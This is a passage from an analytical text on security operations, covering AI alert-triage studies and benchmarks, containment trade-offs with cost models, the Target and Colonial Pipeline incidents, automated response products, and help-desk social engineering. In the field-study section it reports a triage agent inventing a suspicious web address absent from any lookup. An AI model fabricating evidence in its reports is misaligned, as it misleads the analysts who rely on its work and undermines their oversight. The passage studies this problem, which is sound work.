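Few studies show how AI triage performs in real SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small number had tested a system in production or in the field. The university study by Banstola and colleagues is one of the most detailed recent examples. In the last four months of their fieldwork, six analysts used the AI agent on 108 tickets, and the researchers compared each of the agent's draft reports with the analyst's final report.

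Analysts used at least some of the text in the agent's draft in 91 per cent of cases, but they kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent. When they rejected a recommendation, they usually left the investigation in the report and deleted the proposed action. The agent's evidence was therefore more useful to them than its judgement.

The published counts imply the following pattern of verdicts.

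| Agent's verdict | Alerts | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less alarming. Twenty-six of the changes closed uncertain alerts as benign, including the 15 about students' network tunnels. Banstola and colleagues call the tunnel problem a missing prior. In the formula, the agent had no local value for b, the share of tunnels on this network that are malicious. A sentence in the agent's instructions could supply that value, but it might also hide a real attack, as an exception for the backup might.

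Missing local knowledge does not explain all of the disagreements. In seven cases the agent concluded that an alert was malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the agent. That alert linked to a known piece of malware as background documentation, and the agent reported the malware as if it had been found on the user's computer. Five others depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a malicious pattern. In four of these, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. The analyst and the agent seem to have disagreed about whether a blocked attempt from a reputable cloud provider should count as malicious. They had the same facts, so more data would not settle the disagreement, but a clearer definition of the verdict might.

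In 12 cases the agent's tools returned nothing about a device, its user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst found the information by hand. In another case, the agent invented a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. That alert was also about a tunnel, and the invented address fitted the detection rule's pattern.

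Analysts hardly used the agent until it gave them a quick way to check its lookups. In its first four weeks they ran only three tickets through it. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted, and the analysts ran 105 tickets in the following two months. The language model could not produce images, so a screenshot was good evidence that a lookup had happened, though the agent could still have missed lookups it should have made. The three most frequent users thought the agent saved them time. The researchers estimate the saving at 30 to 50 per cent, but that figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

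None of these figures measures accuracy. Analysts chose which alerts to give the agent and saw its report before deciding. The SOC's managers allowed only experienced analysts to use it, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. No independent investigator checked the results, so if the agent missed an attack and the analyst accepted its report, the study would have recorded a successful closure. This makes the agreement on all 38 benign verdicts the hardest result to interpret.

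### Searches that find nothing

Researchers can count missed attacks only if they already know what caused each alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) created ALERT-BENCH, a test built from such alerts. They replayed four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM and labelled the resulting alerts by matching them to a record of the attacker's actions. Their sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. An agent received one alert at a time, could search the SIEM for more information, and either escalated or dismissed the alert.

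The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three lookups and then decides.
- ReAct makes up to five, choosing each one in response to the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine reaches a decision, criticises it and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification reaches a decision, then writes and answers questions to check it.

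All five methods missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, had the best balance of precision and recall. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert but missed 70.2 per cent. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may miss fewer attacks, so the patterns in the errors matter more than the exact rates.

ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts it investigated when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned records. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88 per cent of attacks when every search came back empty.

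An empty search result is evidence of safety only if an attack would probably have left something for that search to find. Suppose an agent investigating FILES-04 searches for failed logins and finds none. An intruder who stole a valid password would not have caused any, so the result barely changes the probability that a password was stolen. A search over the wrong hours would be just as uninformative. The agents had no step for checking, before they closed an alert, whether they had searched in the right places.

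However, the agent had retrieved at least some records in 391 of the 602 attacks missed across the five approaches, so empty searches do not explain most of these errors. The alerts that produced empty searches may also have been harder to investigate, so the comparison does not prove that the empty results caused the agent to dismiss them.

Self-review made decisions less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but introduced 132 errors. Self-Refine mostly erred by escalating harmless alerts, while Chain-of-Verification mostly erred by dismissing attacks it had previously caught. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed its decision, it had retrieved no new record. It was usually reinterpreting the same evidence, so there was little reason to expect the second decision to be more accurate.

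The agents also tended to gather less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although dismissal is the riskier decision. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating. Three other approaches showed the same tendency.

Much of the missing evidence seems to have been available. Together, the five approaches caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, although the best single approach caught only 134. An organisation could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them flagged it as an attack, but it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts and still miss 26 attacks.

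### Making an alert harder to close

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a system, AIDA, which divides an investigation among four components. The Strategist decides what to search for. The Executor, ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or found nothing. Once the Strategist has enough evidence or has used up its five searches, it must give a verdict and cite the records that support it. The Adversary then looks for contradictions and missing evidence. It receives the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it does not simply adopt the same assumptions. The Judge then either decides the case or sends it back for another round of searches.

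The Judge applies a stricter standard to dismissing an alert than to escalating it. Escalation requires concrete evidence of an attack, while dismissal requires either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the case. The Judge treats a search that finds nothing as inconclusive unless that result supports a harmless explanation.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attacks (3.1 per cent) and escalated about 12 harmless alerts. As intended, it searched more before dismissing an alert (4.79 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.27). Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost roughly 11 US cents.

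The debate between the agents contributed little to catching attacks. Tsegai and colleagues tested reduced versions of the system on 300 of the alerts, which included 54 attacks. The Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system. The other roles mainly reduced false positives, from five to one. Removing the Judge and letting the Adversary decide made the results clearly worse, but the test was too small to show whether the Adversary itself helped. Most of the improvement over the five earlier approaches therefore probably came from how AIDA gathers and records evidence, and from its instructions, which the researchers had adjusted using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

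AIDA's accuracy also depended on the underlying model, but size alone didn't explain the differences. On the 300 alerts, AIDA made the same number of errors of each kind with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. It missed about nine attacks in ten with the slightly smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

AIDA's precision of 94.8 per cent depends heavily on the share of alerts that are real attacks, which was 18 per cent in this sample. If AIDA kept the same error rates in a SOC where only 0.01 per cent of alerts are real, fewer than one in a hundred of its escalations would be an attack. It could still be worthwhile, because analysts would receive only about 1 per cent of the alerts.

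### What the benchmark leaves out

The detection rules behind the sample raise a more serious question about what ALERT-BENCH measures.

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server returned a "bad request" error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated errors of this kind from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| General network warning | 0 | 275 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
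| All others | 2 | 41 |

Two rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and for none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attacks with no false positives, which is better than AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have identified those rules without the labels, which the agents did not have. But the fact that such a simple policy would have worked means that the same kind of alert almost never required different decisions in different circumstances.

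That is what makes the backup and the tunnels difficult. On an ordinary company's website, broken links and faulty programs also cause errors like these, and an analyst has to work out which ones an attacker caused. ALERT-BENCH contains few such choices, and its search tools offer no backup schedules, change records or approvals. It is therefore a good test of whether an agent gathers evidence and draws reasonable conclusions, but a weak test of whether it can recognise what is normal for one organisation. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events stay ambiguous without such information and suggest adding tools that supply it.

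On a second recording from the same collection, with different attacks and a lower share of them, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge both accepted the incomplete evidence. A separate reviewer can find weaknesses in the evidence it receives, but it may not detect that a different search would have revealed the rest of the attack.

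Scores are lower on data from working SOCs. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of LLM agents on investigations from production environments, covering events such as unusual logins and password changes. Its labels included a category for suspicious but expected behaviour, such as the nightly backup. On alerts that needed action, the system achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent using the same tools. AIDA scored 0.958 on ALERT-BENCH. The studies used different alerts and labels, so the gap does not measure how much harder local context makes the task, but it is a reason not to expect AIDA's benchmark results in a working SOC.

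### Learning one organisation's standards

An organisation's past decisions contain some of the local knowledge that a general model lacks. REFINE (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a system from researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, tries to extract this knowledge. The researchers give an LLM alerts that a large company's analysts have already escalated or dismissed, and it writes a document, called a skill, of at most a few thousand words. The skill contains principles, steps, lessons from past cases and exceptions. A triage agent follows it when deciding whether to escalate new alerts.

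The system improves the document by trial and error. It applies the current version to a small batch of past alerts, giving priority to threats it missed, and an LLM revises the text in response to the mistakes. A revision survives only if recall on the batch does not fall and either recall or accuracy improves. The system then tests the best revisions on the full set of 100 past alerts. If S is a version of the document, the final choice is the one that solves

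maximise Accuracy(S), subject to Recall(S) = 1.

So the system rejects any version that would have dismissed even one alert that the analysts escalated, however much work it would save. If no version passes, REFINE returns nothing and people continue to triage every alert.

One run shows why the constraint matters. The alerts were for programs that read the part of Windows holding login secrets, which both password thieves and some security software do. With the first version, the agent escalated nearly everything and was right 56 per cent of the time. A revision that told the agent to trust programs with certain reassuring features raised accuracy to 86 per cent, but the agent then dismissed two of the eight real threats. With a later version, it reached 94 per cent and missed one. The system rejected both revisions and chose a version with 91 per cent accuracy and no missed threats. This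 version required the agent to escalate unfamiliar software that had a valid digital signature but lacked other identifying information.

In the escalation formula, the constraint amounts to treating every missed threat as infinitely harmful. This is simple and cautious but ignores differences between systems. A missed threat to a spare test machine can block a revision just as a missed threat to the payroll server can.

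Chen and colleagues then tested the chosen documents on 150 later alerts of each type. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Type of alert | Threats in later sample | Recall, LLM without the document | Recall, REFINE | Harmless alerts REFINE closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 97.7% | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 77.3% | 80.7% | 76% |
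| Access to login secrets | 19 | 82.7% | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

REFINE kept perfect recall for three of the four alert types. For suspicious programs, it had missed no threats in the earlier alerts but dismissed about 12 of the 60 in the later ones, a recall of 80.7 per cent. Perfect recall on past alerts therefore did not guarantee perfect recall on later ones. Two general methods for improving an LLM's instructions, which had no recall constraint, achieved only 49 and 58 per cent recall on these alerts.

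The successes also have limits. The later sample of alerts about contact with an attacker's server contained only five threats. A system that misses one threat in five would still catch all five about a third of the time, and the same LLM caught them all without the document. The phishing result is much stronger evidence because it covers 66 threats. However, REFINE achieved it by closing only about a third of the harmless emails, so analysts would still have had to read the rest.

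The alerts about login secrets show how quickly local knowledge goes out of date. The document's guidance was correct for an average of 91 per cent of the earlier alerts, but only 54 per cent of the later ones. The company had introduced new security tools and office applications, and programs absent from the earlier sample caused 88 per cent of the later harmless alerts. REFINE correctly closed 87.5 per cent of the harmless alerts from familiar programs, but only 47.4 per cent of those from new ones. Because the document instructed the agent to escalate when in doubt, the change created extra work but no missed threats. Someone at the company presumably knew that the new software was legitimate, and a list of approved installations might have avoided much of this work.

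Chen and colleagues plan for such changes by relearning the document from recent alerts when its accuracy drops or a spot check finds that the agent has closed a real threat. A drop in accuracy is fairly easy to notice, but missed threats are harder to find because they are rare. If one closed alert in 10,000 is a threat and analysts recheck 100 a day, they will come across one about every 100 days.

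Like any classifier trained on analysts' verdicts, REFINE also inherits their mistakes, and its measured recall does not reflect them. A "threat" in these tests is an alert that an analyst escalated, so recall could be perfect even if the analysts habitually closed alerts about a certain kind of real attack. Chen and colleagues accept this deliberately because they aim to reproduce the organisation's own standards. When analysts disagree widely, as those at the Indonesian telecoms operator did, a single document may turn one side's habits into policy without anyone having chosen them.

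### Moving a model to another organisation

If triage depends on local standards, a model trained in one organisation should do worse in another. Ghifiardi and Rachman tested this by applying two anomaly detectors trained on the telecoms operator's alerts, without retraining, to 237,783 events from an Indonesian government health agency. Each detector used seven simple features, including alert category, traffic direction and time of day.

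The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen harmless alert. Guessing scores 0.5. One detector scored 0.71 at the telecoms operator but 0.47 at the health agency, slightly worse than guessing. The other detector did about as badly at the health agency. Among the 33,289 alerts that each detector ranked highest, 61 and 63 per cent were threats, compared with 66 per cent expected in a random selection.

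Part of this failure came from differences in data formats, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that triage knowledge does not transfer. The health agency used a different SIEM, which did not record all of the same features. Ghifiardi and Rachman used its severity score in place of the alert's category and its credibility score in place of the direction of traffic. The second substitution makes little sense, because a credibility score measures how far the system trusts a report, not whether data is entering or leaving the network. The export also lacked the field for login events.

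The alert's category mattered most. At the telecoms operator, it alone separated threats from harmless alerts almost perfectly (AUC 0.995). When the researchers removed it and tested the detectors on the operator's own data, the detectors' scores fell to 0.41 and 0.43, lower than at the health agency. The detectors had evidently learned little that worked without the category, so they would probably have failed at any organisation that categorised its alerts differently. Threats also made up about half of the operator's alerts and two-thirds of the agency's. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two factors from real differences in what the organisations consider normal.

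An LLM agent might cope better with unfamiliar formats, including mismatched columns, because it can read a field's name and description. It would still have to learn which tunnels, backups and office programs are ordinary at a new organisation. Banstola and colleagues leave open how easily an agent designed around one SOC could move to another. For their own detectors, Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend that the two organisations first agree on what each field means. The new organisation would then retrain the detectors on 30 days of its own labelled alerts and test them on another 30 days before relying on them.

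## Threat response: when to act before the facts are in

Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, but containing a harmless event can interrupt other people's work and sometimes shut down a whole factory. Responders therefore want to be surer before they act than triage requires, but while they look for more evidence, an attacker may be stealing data or encrypting files.

Suppose the transfer from FILES-04 has just started, the analyst can't find the backup schedule, and nobody on the storage team answers the phone. The analyst knows which server and account are sending data, how much, and to what address. They don't know whether anyone approved the transfer, whether an intruder controls other machines, or what will stop working if the server goes offline.

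### What each action stops and breaks

Most containment decisions are a choice among four actions.

| Action | What it stops | What it can break | How quickly staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Traffic to that address, until the attacker uses another | Any legitimate service at the same address | Minutes |
| Disable an account | New logins with that account | The owner's work, and scheduled programs that use the account | Minutes, once the owner reaches someone with the right permissions |
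| Isolate a machine | Spread to other machines and theft over the network | Everything that depends on the machine | Minutes to reconnect it, longer to repair interrupted work |
| Shut down a service | All activity through the service, including the attacker's | The work of everyone who uses it | Hours or days, if it needs checks and a careful restart |

Each containment action also leaves gaps. An intruder who is already logged in may stay logged in after the account is disabled, so responders usually end open sessions as well. Malware on an isolated machine can go on encrypting that machine's files, and no containment action brings back data that has already left the network.

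For FILES-04, the narrowest choice is to block the destination address. If the transfer is a theft, the block interrupts it. If it is the backup, the company misses one night's copy, which the storage team can probably make the next morning. Isolating the server would do more against an intruder who can switch to another address, but it would also cut staff off from their files. The analyst could block the address first, then find out whether isolation is necessary. However, an intruder who notices the block may start destroying files.

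A security action is often simple to undo in software, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can re-enable a disabled account or release a contained device from a central list of actions. trackr.live's blog post *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* gives the example of a user who can't reach anyone for 90 minutes after their machine is wrongly isolated. If that user was running a production line, reconnecting the machine would not recover the lost output.

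### The cost of waiting

The choice between acting and waiting can be modelled as a race. Suppose it will take T hours to find out whether an attack is real. Let p be the probability that it is, d the damage a real attack does per hour, F the fixed cost of stopping and restarting the system, and k the cost of each hour without it. A responder who waits risks T hours of damage. A responder who acts at once risks an unnecessary interruption, which lasts until the investigation clears the system. Acting at once is better when

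p × d × T > (1 − p) × (F + k × T).

The formula leaves out the losses from interrupting a system that really is under attack, because the responder would have to interrupt it anyway. It also assumes that containment works and that damage grows steadily.

Suppose the same suspicious program appears on an office laptop and on a computer that controls a factory's production line. The evidence is identical, and in both cases the investigation will take two hours. The amounts below are invented and could be in any currency.

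| | Office laptop | Factory controller |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a real attack (p) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Time to investigate (T) | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Damage per hour if real (d) | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of stopping and restarting (F) | 100 | 300,000 |
| Cost per hour without it (k) | 50 | 50,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Expected loss from acting at once | 140 | 280,000 |
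| Better choice | Isolate now | Investigate first |

Immediate isolation becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 2 per cent for the laptop and 91 per cent for the controller. A playbook rule to isolate any machine at 50 per cent would therefore be wrong for both. It would leave the laptop connected at 30 per cent and stop the factory at 60 per cent.

Whether to stop the factory immediately depends heavily on what an intruder could do with the controller. If they could wreck a million's worth of machinery an hour, waiting would cost 600,000 on average, and the factory should stop at once. The engineers who run the line probably know whether an intruder could do that much damage, but a security analyst looking at an alert probably does not.

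### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, as well as personal data on up to 70 million customers. The company's chief financial officer described its monitoring to a Senate committee in *Testimony of John Mulligan* (2014). Target logged more than a billion activities a day. Software reduced these to a few hundred events for the security operations center, which opened dozens of cases daily. The center had evaluated some of the intruders' activity before the company knew about the theft.

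The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a more detailed timeline, although its staff relied largely on press reports and outside analyses. The attackers entered the network on 12 November. Target's detection software raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when they installed programs to send stolen data out, and again around midnight on 2 December, when they updated those programs. They began sending data out that day. The software could have deleted the programs automatically, but the security team had not allowed it to. Target began its own investigation only after the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December, and it removed the malware from nearly all its tills on 15 December.

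The written rules had settled which protections Target needed. In September 2013 the company had been certified against the card industry's security standard, which Mulligan said involved about 300 requirements. Neither he nor the committee's staff mention a rule about what analysts had to do when such an alert arrived. The response was left to people. Someone had chosen to keep automatic deletion off, and the analysts then judged that the intruders' activity "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to a company statement in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*.

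In hindsight, deleting an unknown program from a server seems minor compared with losing 40 million card numbers. Even if only one such alert in 1,000 was real, automatic deletion would have been worthwhile as long as a mistaken deletion did less than about a thousandth of the harm of a theft. The analysts had less information at the time. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff accept that it could have looked like a false positive if the system raised alarms often. To judge the analysts fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

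Target did not need to respond within seconds. About two days passed between the first of these alerts and the first transfer of data out of the company, so an analyst who investigated the next morning could still have stopped it.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before five in the morning on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in its office network. The company's chief executive described the response in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). The employee told the control centre's operations supervisor, who ordered the whole pipeline shut down. Staff began at about 5:55 and had closed all 5,500 miles by 6:10. They did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, but they wanted to keep it out of the separate network that controls the pipeline.

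Colonial's procedures already gave everyone in the company "stop work authority" if they believed its systems were unsafe. In an interview published by the Boston broadcaster GBH (2021), the chief executive added that employees who identify a risk have to contain it immediately. The company had therefore decided that safety came before deliveries. The supervisor still had to judge whether a ransom note on an office computer was a risk to the pipeline, and whether to stop all of it.

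Colonial's response plan contained nothing about paying a ransom, its chief executive, Blount, said at the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). He decided to negotiate on the evening of the shutdown, and the company paid about $4.4 million the next day for a tool to unlock its files. Colonial had an agreed priority for responding to a possible danger to the pipeline, but Blount had none to guide him in choosing between rewarding criminals and risking a longer fuel shortage.

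The pipeline did not restart until 12 May, and nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel. By the June hearing, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control network. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that even a "one percent chance" that they had reached it was enough to justify the shutdown.

In the model, acting on a 1 per cent chance makes sense only if the damage from waiting would be at least 99 times the cost of an unnecessary shutdown. That is conceivable for a pipeline that moves 100 million gallons of fuel a day, since an intruder might cause a spill or an explosion. But Blount offered no estimate, and he was defending a decision his company had already made. Drivers and businesses outside the company also bore much of the cost. When a senator asked whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had included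 the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy, Blount replied that the company had not approached it that way.

Nobody knew at the time that the control network was apparently clean, so its condition does not prove that the supervisor was wrong. The five-day outage also had causes other than the shutdown order. The attack had damaged office systems that the company needed to run the pipeline, so a stoppage might have followed even if the supervisor had waited. Staff also had to check for physical sabotage, and drove more than 29,000 miles along the route. They shortened the outage where they could by keeping the pipeline under pressure, which made it quicker to restart, and by running small sections by hand.

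An earlier response could have been much less disruptive. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the attackers had entered on 29 April through an old remote-access account that the company had never deactivated. Disabling the account that day would probably have interrupted nobody's work. By 7 May, the attack had spread so far that staff thought they had to stop the whole pipeline. Delay can therefore increase the disruption from containment as well as the damage from the attack, which the simple model leaves out.

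Colonial had little chance to act on 29 April. The attackers had a valid password, so their login would have raised an alert only if the company had set up alerts for logins at unusual times or from unusual places. Idaho National Laboratory lists 24 signs that staff were relatively likely to notice before the ransom note appeared. But its analysts had no public technical report on the attack, so they relied partly on what the same ransomware had done elsewhere.

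### From scripts to products that act alone

In the simplest automated response, a SOAR platform follows a scripted playbook, disabling the account or isolating the machine whenever a certain alert appears. The experts in Stevens and colleagues' study warned that such a script can lock out the administrators trying to stop an attack.

Newer products automatically select which accounts and machines to contain. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a widely sold example, works in three stages, according to Microsoft. The software first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts or machines the attacker controls, and finally contains them without waiting for an analyst.

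*Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024), a slide presentation, shows why combining signals helps. In its example, a user clicks a link in an email, the user's computer connects to an outside address, and somebody signs in to the user's account from the same address. Each event could be harmless, but together they suggest that a fake login page has captured the user's credentials and that an attacker is now using them.

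These products also allow for differences between machines. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that containment can depend on a device's role, with critical systems contained more selectively. Microsoft lets customers exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses. A factory could exclude its controller to avoid a mistaken shutdown, but it would then need people ready to respond if an attacker reached the controller.

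Microsoft has a preview version of the software that can also act on accounts and systems run by other companies, including Okta, which manages logins, and Amazon's cloud service AWS. The trackr.live post describes another preview, from 2026, in which the software can fully isolate a device rather than only contain it.

### Vendors' claims and independent evidence

Microsoft reports that it tests new detectors in audit mode, which records the actions they would have taken without carrying them out, and releases only those that meet strict quality requirements. It also promises that staff can undo every automatic action. These are sensible precautions. Partyka's slides advertise "99%+ confidence", but a vendor's stated confidence is not a measured error rate.

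Whether it matters if the true probability of an attack is 99 or 90 per cent depends on the machine. Isolating the laptop in the example is clearly right at either figure. For the factory controller, waiting would cost 39,600 on average at 99 per cent and acting 4,000, so the software should isolate it. At 90 per cent, waiting would cost 36,000 and acting 40,000, so the software should leave it running. The factory therefore needs evidence for the claim, which a company with only laptops can take on trust.

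There appear to be no independent published figures from 2025 or 2026 on how often these products contain the wrong account or machine, or how often staff reverse the products' actions. The speeds that Li and colleagues and Tsegai and colleagues reported for their agents cover investigation but not containment, and neither study tested whether containment would have been the right decision.

The most recent evidence on harm comes from practitioners' own accounts. At a May 2026 workshop on security decisions made by AI, run by the cybersecurity professional association ISC2 (2026), almost everyone reported negative outcomes from such a decision, and almost nobody could claim that their processes were fully documented and defensible. These accounts do not show how often AI decisions go wrong. A negative outcome could be anything from a quarantined file to a stopped server, and people with bad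 experiences may have been more likely to attend.

ISC2 also found that organisations commonly configured AI tools before and during deployment but adjusted them much less often afterwards. This is a particular problem for containment, because how disruptive it is to isolate a machine depends on what the machine is used for, and that changes. For example, a spare server that was safe to disconnect in January may be running payroll by June.

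Counting reversals would not be enough to measure wrongful actions. Staff also release accounts and machines after dealing with a real attack, as Microsoft instructs, so the software's records can contain many reversals of correct decisions. Some mistakes will also never be reversed, for instance if a user switches to another computer. A useful study would have investigators classify each action as right or wrong, and would report the type of machine and how long people were without it.

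### When speed is worth the risk

The best argument for letting software act alone is that some attacks finish before a person can decide. The chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs said that attackers took nearly 100 gigabytes from Colonial in two hours. At a steady rate, about half of the data would have been gone if an analyst had taken an hour to decide whether to block the theft. Target's attackers took two weeks to collect 11 gigabytes, so an hour's delay would have made little difference.

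This argument applies only to attacks that the software detects. An automatic system would not have blocked the intruder who logged in to Colonial with a valid password unless something about the login had looked suspicious. Fast containment also helps little if the software detects the attack only when the ransom note appears.

Practitioners disagree about how much risk is worth taking. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one analyst (A4) warned that automated actions are too risky and questioned whether they were feasible. Another (A1) thought that acting late was more dangerous than an LLM misclassifying an event. If the software locks an account by accident, A1 said, "it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day.

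A1 and A4 may disagree partly because of their jobs. A4 works for a company that monitors other organisations' systems, and A1 works for an in-house SOC. An outside provider is likely to know less about what a machine does, and may lose a customer by shutting down the wrong one. This is only a possible explanation, because there is just one analyst on each side.

The chief security officers whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed considered automation essential because their systems raise billions of alerts a day. That is a strong reason to automate triage but a weaker reason to automate containment, since only a small fraction of alerts require it. People may have time to approve the few actions that could stop a factory, even if they can't read every alert.

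A1's argument is convincing for most office accounts, where a mistaken lock interrupts one person's work for a few hours and a stolen account could expose the whole company. It is much less convincing for the account of a hospital doctor on night duty, who can't wait until the next day to regain access. It can also fail for an account that no person uses, such as the one that runs the nightly backup. If the software disables that account, there may be no user to complain, and the company might not discover the mistake until it needs the missing copies.

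## How attackers exploit judgement, human and artificial

In most of the cases so far, someone risked a bad decision because a fact was missing. An attacker can cause a bad decision by supplying false information. Tax inspectors and insurers also deal with people who lie to them, but an attacker can study an organisation's procedures in advance, choose whom to approach, and come back with a better story if the first one fails.

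Organisations give staff discretion so that they can make an exception for someone with a good reason, such as an employee who has lost a phone and can't log in before a meeting. An impostor can tell the same story, and may tell it more convincingly because they have rehearsed it.

### What a good story proves

Suppose one in 1,000 callers who ask a help desk for a new password is an impostor, and the help desk asks each caller for their manager's name. How much a correct answer proves depends on how often each kind of caller can give it:

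odds of an impostor after the answer = odds before × (share of impostors who answer correctly ÷ share of honest callers who do).

If 98 per cent of honest callers know the name, and 90 per cent of impostors have looked it up, a correct answer lowers the probability that the caller is an impostor only from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent. If the help desk instead uses a check that 95 per cent of honest callers pass but only 1 per cent of impostors do, passing it lowers the probability to about one in 95,000. A detailed and convincing answer is therefore weak evidence if an impostor could have prepared it.

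Attackers can also make useful evidence less informative. In the triage example, a match with the backup schedule cut the probability of a theft from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, because only 1 per cent of thefts matched. If intruders find the schedule and start copying data at two in the morning to fit it, so that 90 per cent of thefts match, a match leaves the probability at 9 per cent. An analyst who relies on last year's figures will keep closing these alerts.

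### Impostors and help desks

Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information. Help desks are an obvious target because their staff can reset passwords, and an honest caller who needs a reset often can't prove their identity in the usual way. Four well-known breaches illustrate the problem, but the evidence about how the intruders got in varies widely among them.

An attack disrupted MGM Resorts' casinos and hotels in September 2023. In a filing to investors, MGM Resorts (2023) estimated that the attack would reduce earnings by about $100 million and said it had shut down systems to protect customers' information. The filing did not explain how the intruders got in. The popular account, in which they found an employee on LinkedIn and fooled the help desk in a ten-minute call, began as a claim from someone in a ransomware group. Dissent (2023), in *MGM Resorts incident*,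 repeated the claim but warned that MGM had not commented.

Later press reports treated the account as fact, and it is plausible. Insurance Journal's *Group in Casino Hacks Skilled at Duping Workers for Access* (2023) reports that five people familiar with the incident attributed the attack to Scattered Spider, a group skilled at social engineering. MGM's rival Caesars Entertainment (2023) told investors that attackers had used social engineering on a company that provided its IT support. Claims Journal (2024), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that a hacker posing as an employee had contacted the help desk to change a password. Caesars itself thus confirmed the deception it suffered, whereas the account of the call to MGM comes from the attackers and press reports.

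Intruders entered the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025, and the attack cost the company an estimated £300 million in profit, before insurance. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S chairman Archie Norman called the entry "sophisticated impersonation". He said the attackers had not simply asked someone to change a password but "appeared as an individual, with their details", and that the entry also involved a third party. He added that 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on the company's systems, and that an attacker might need to be lucky with only one of them.

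The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit that the bleach maker Clorox filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Clorox put its losses at $380 million and included three partial call transcripts in its complaint. In one, a caller says they have no password and can't connect, and the agent offers to provide a password.

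According to the complaint described in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox's procedures required agents to send callers to a verification tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox alleges that the agents did neither. Over several calls on one day, they allegedly reset an employee's passwords, reset the employee's multi-factor authentication twice, and changed the phone number that received the login codes. The caller then allegedly used the same approach to take over the account of someone who worked in IT security.

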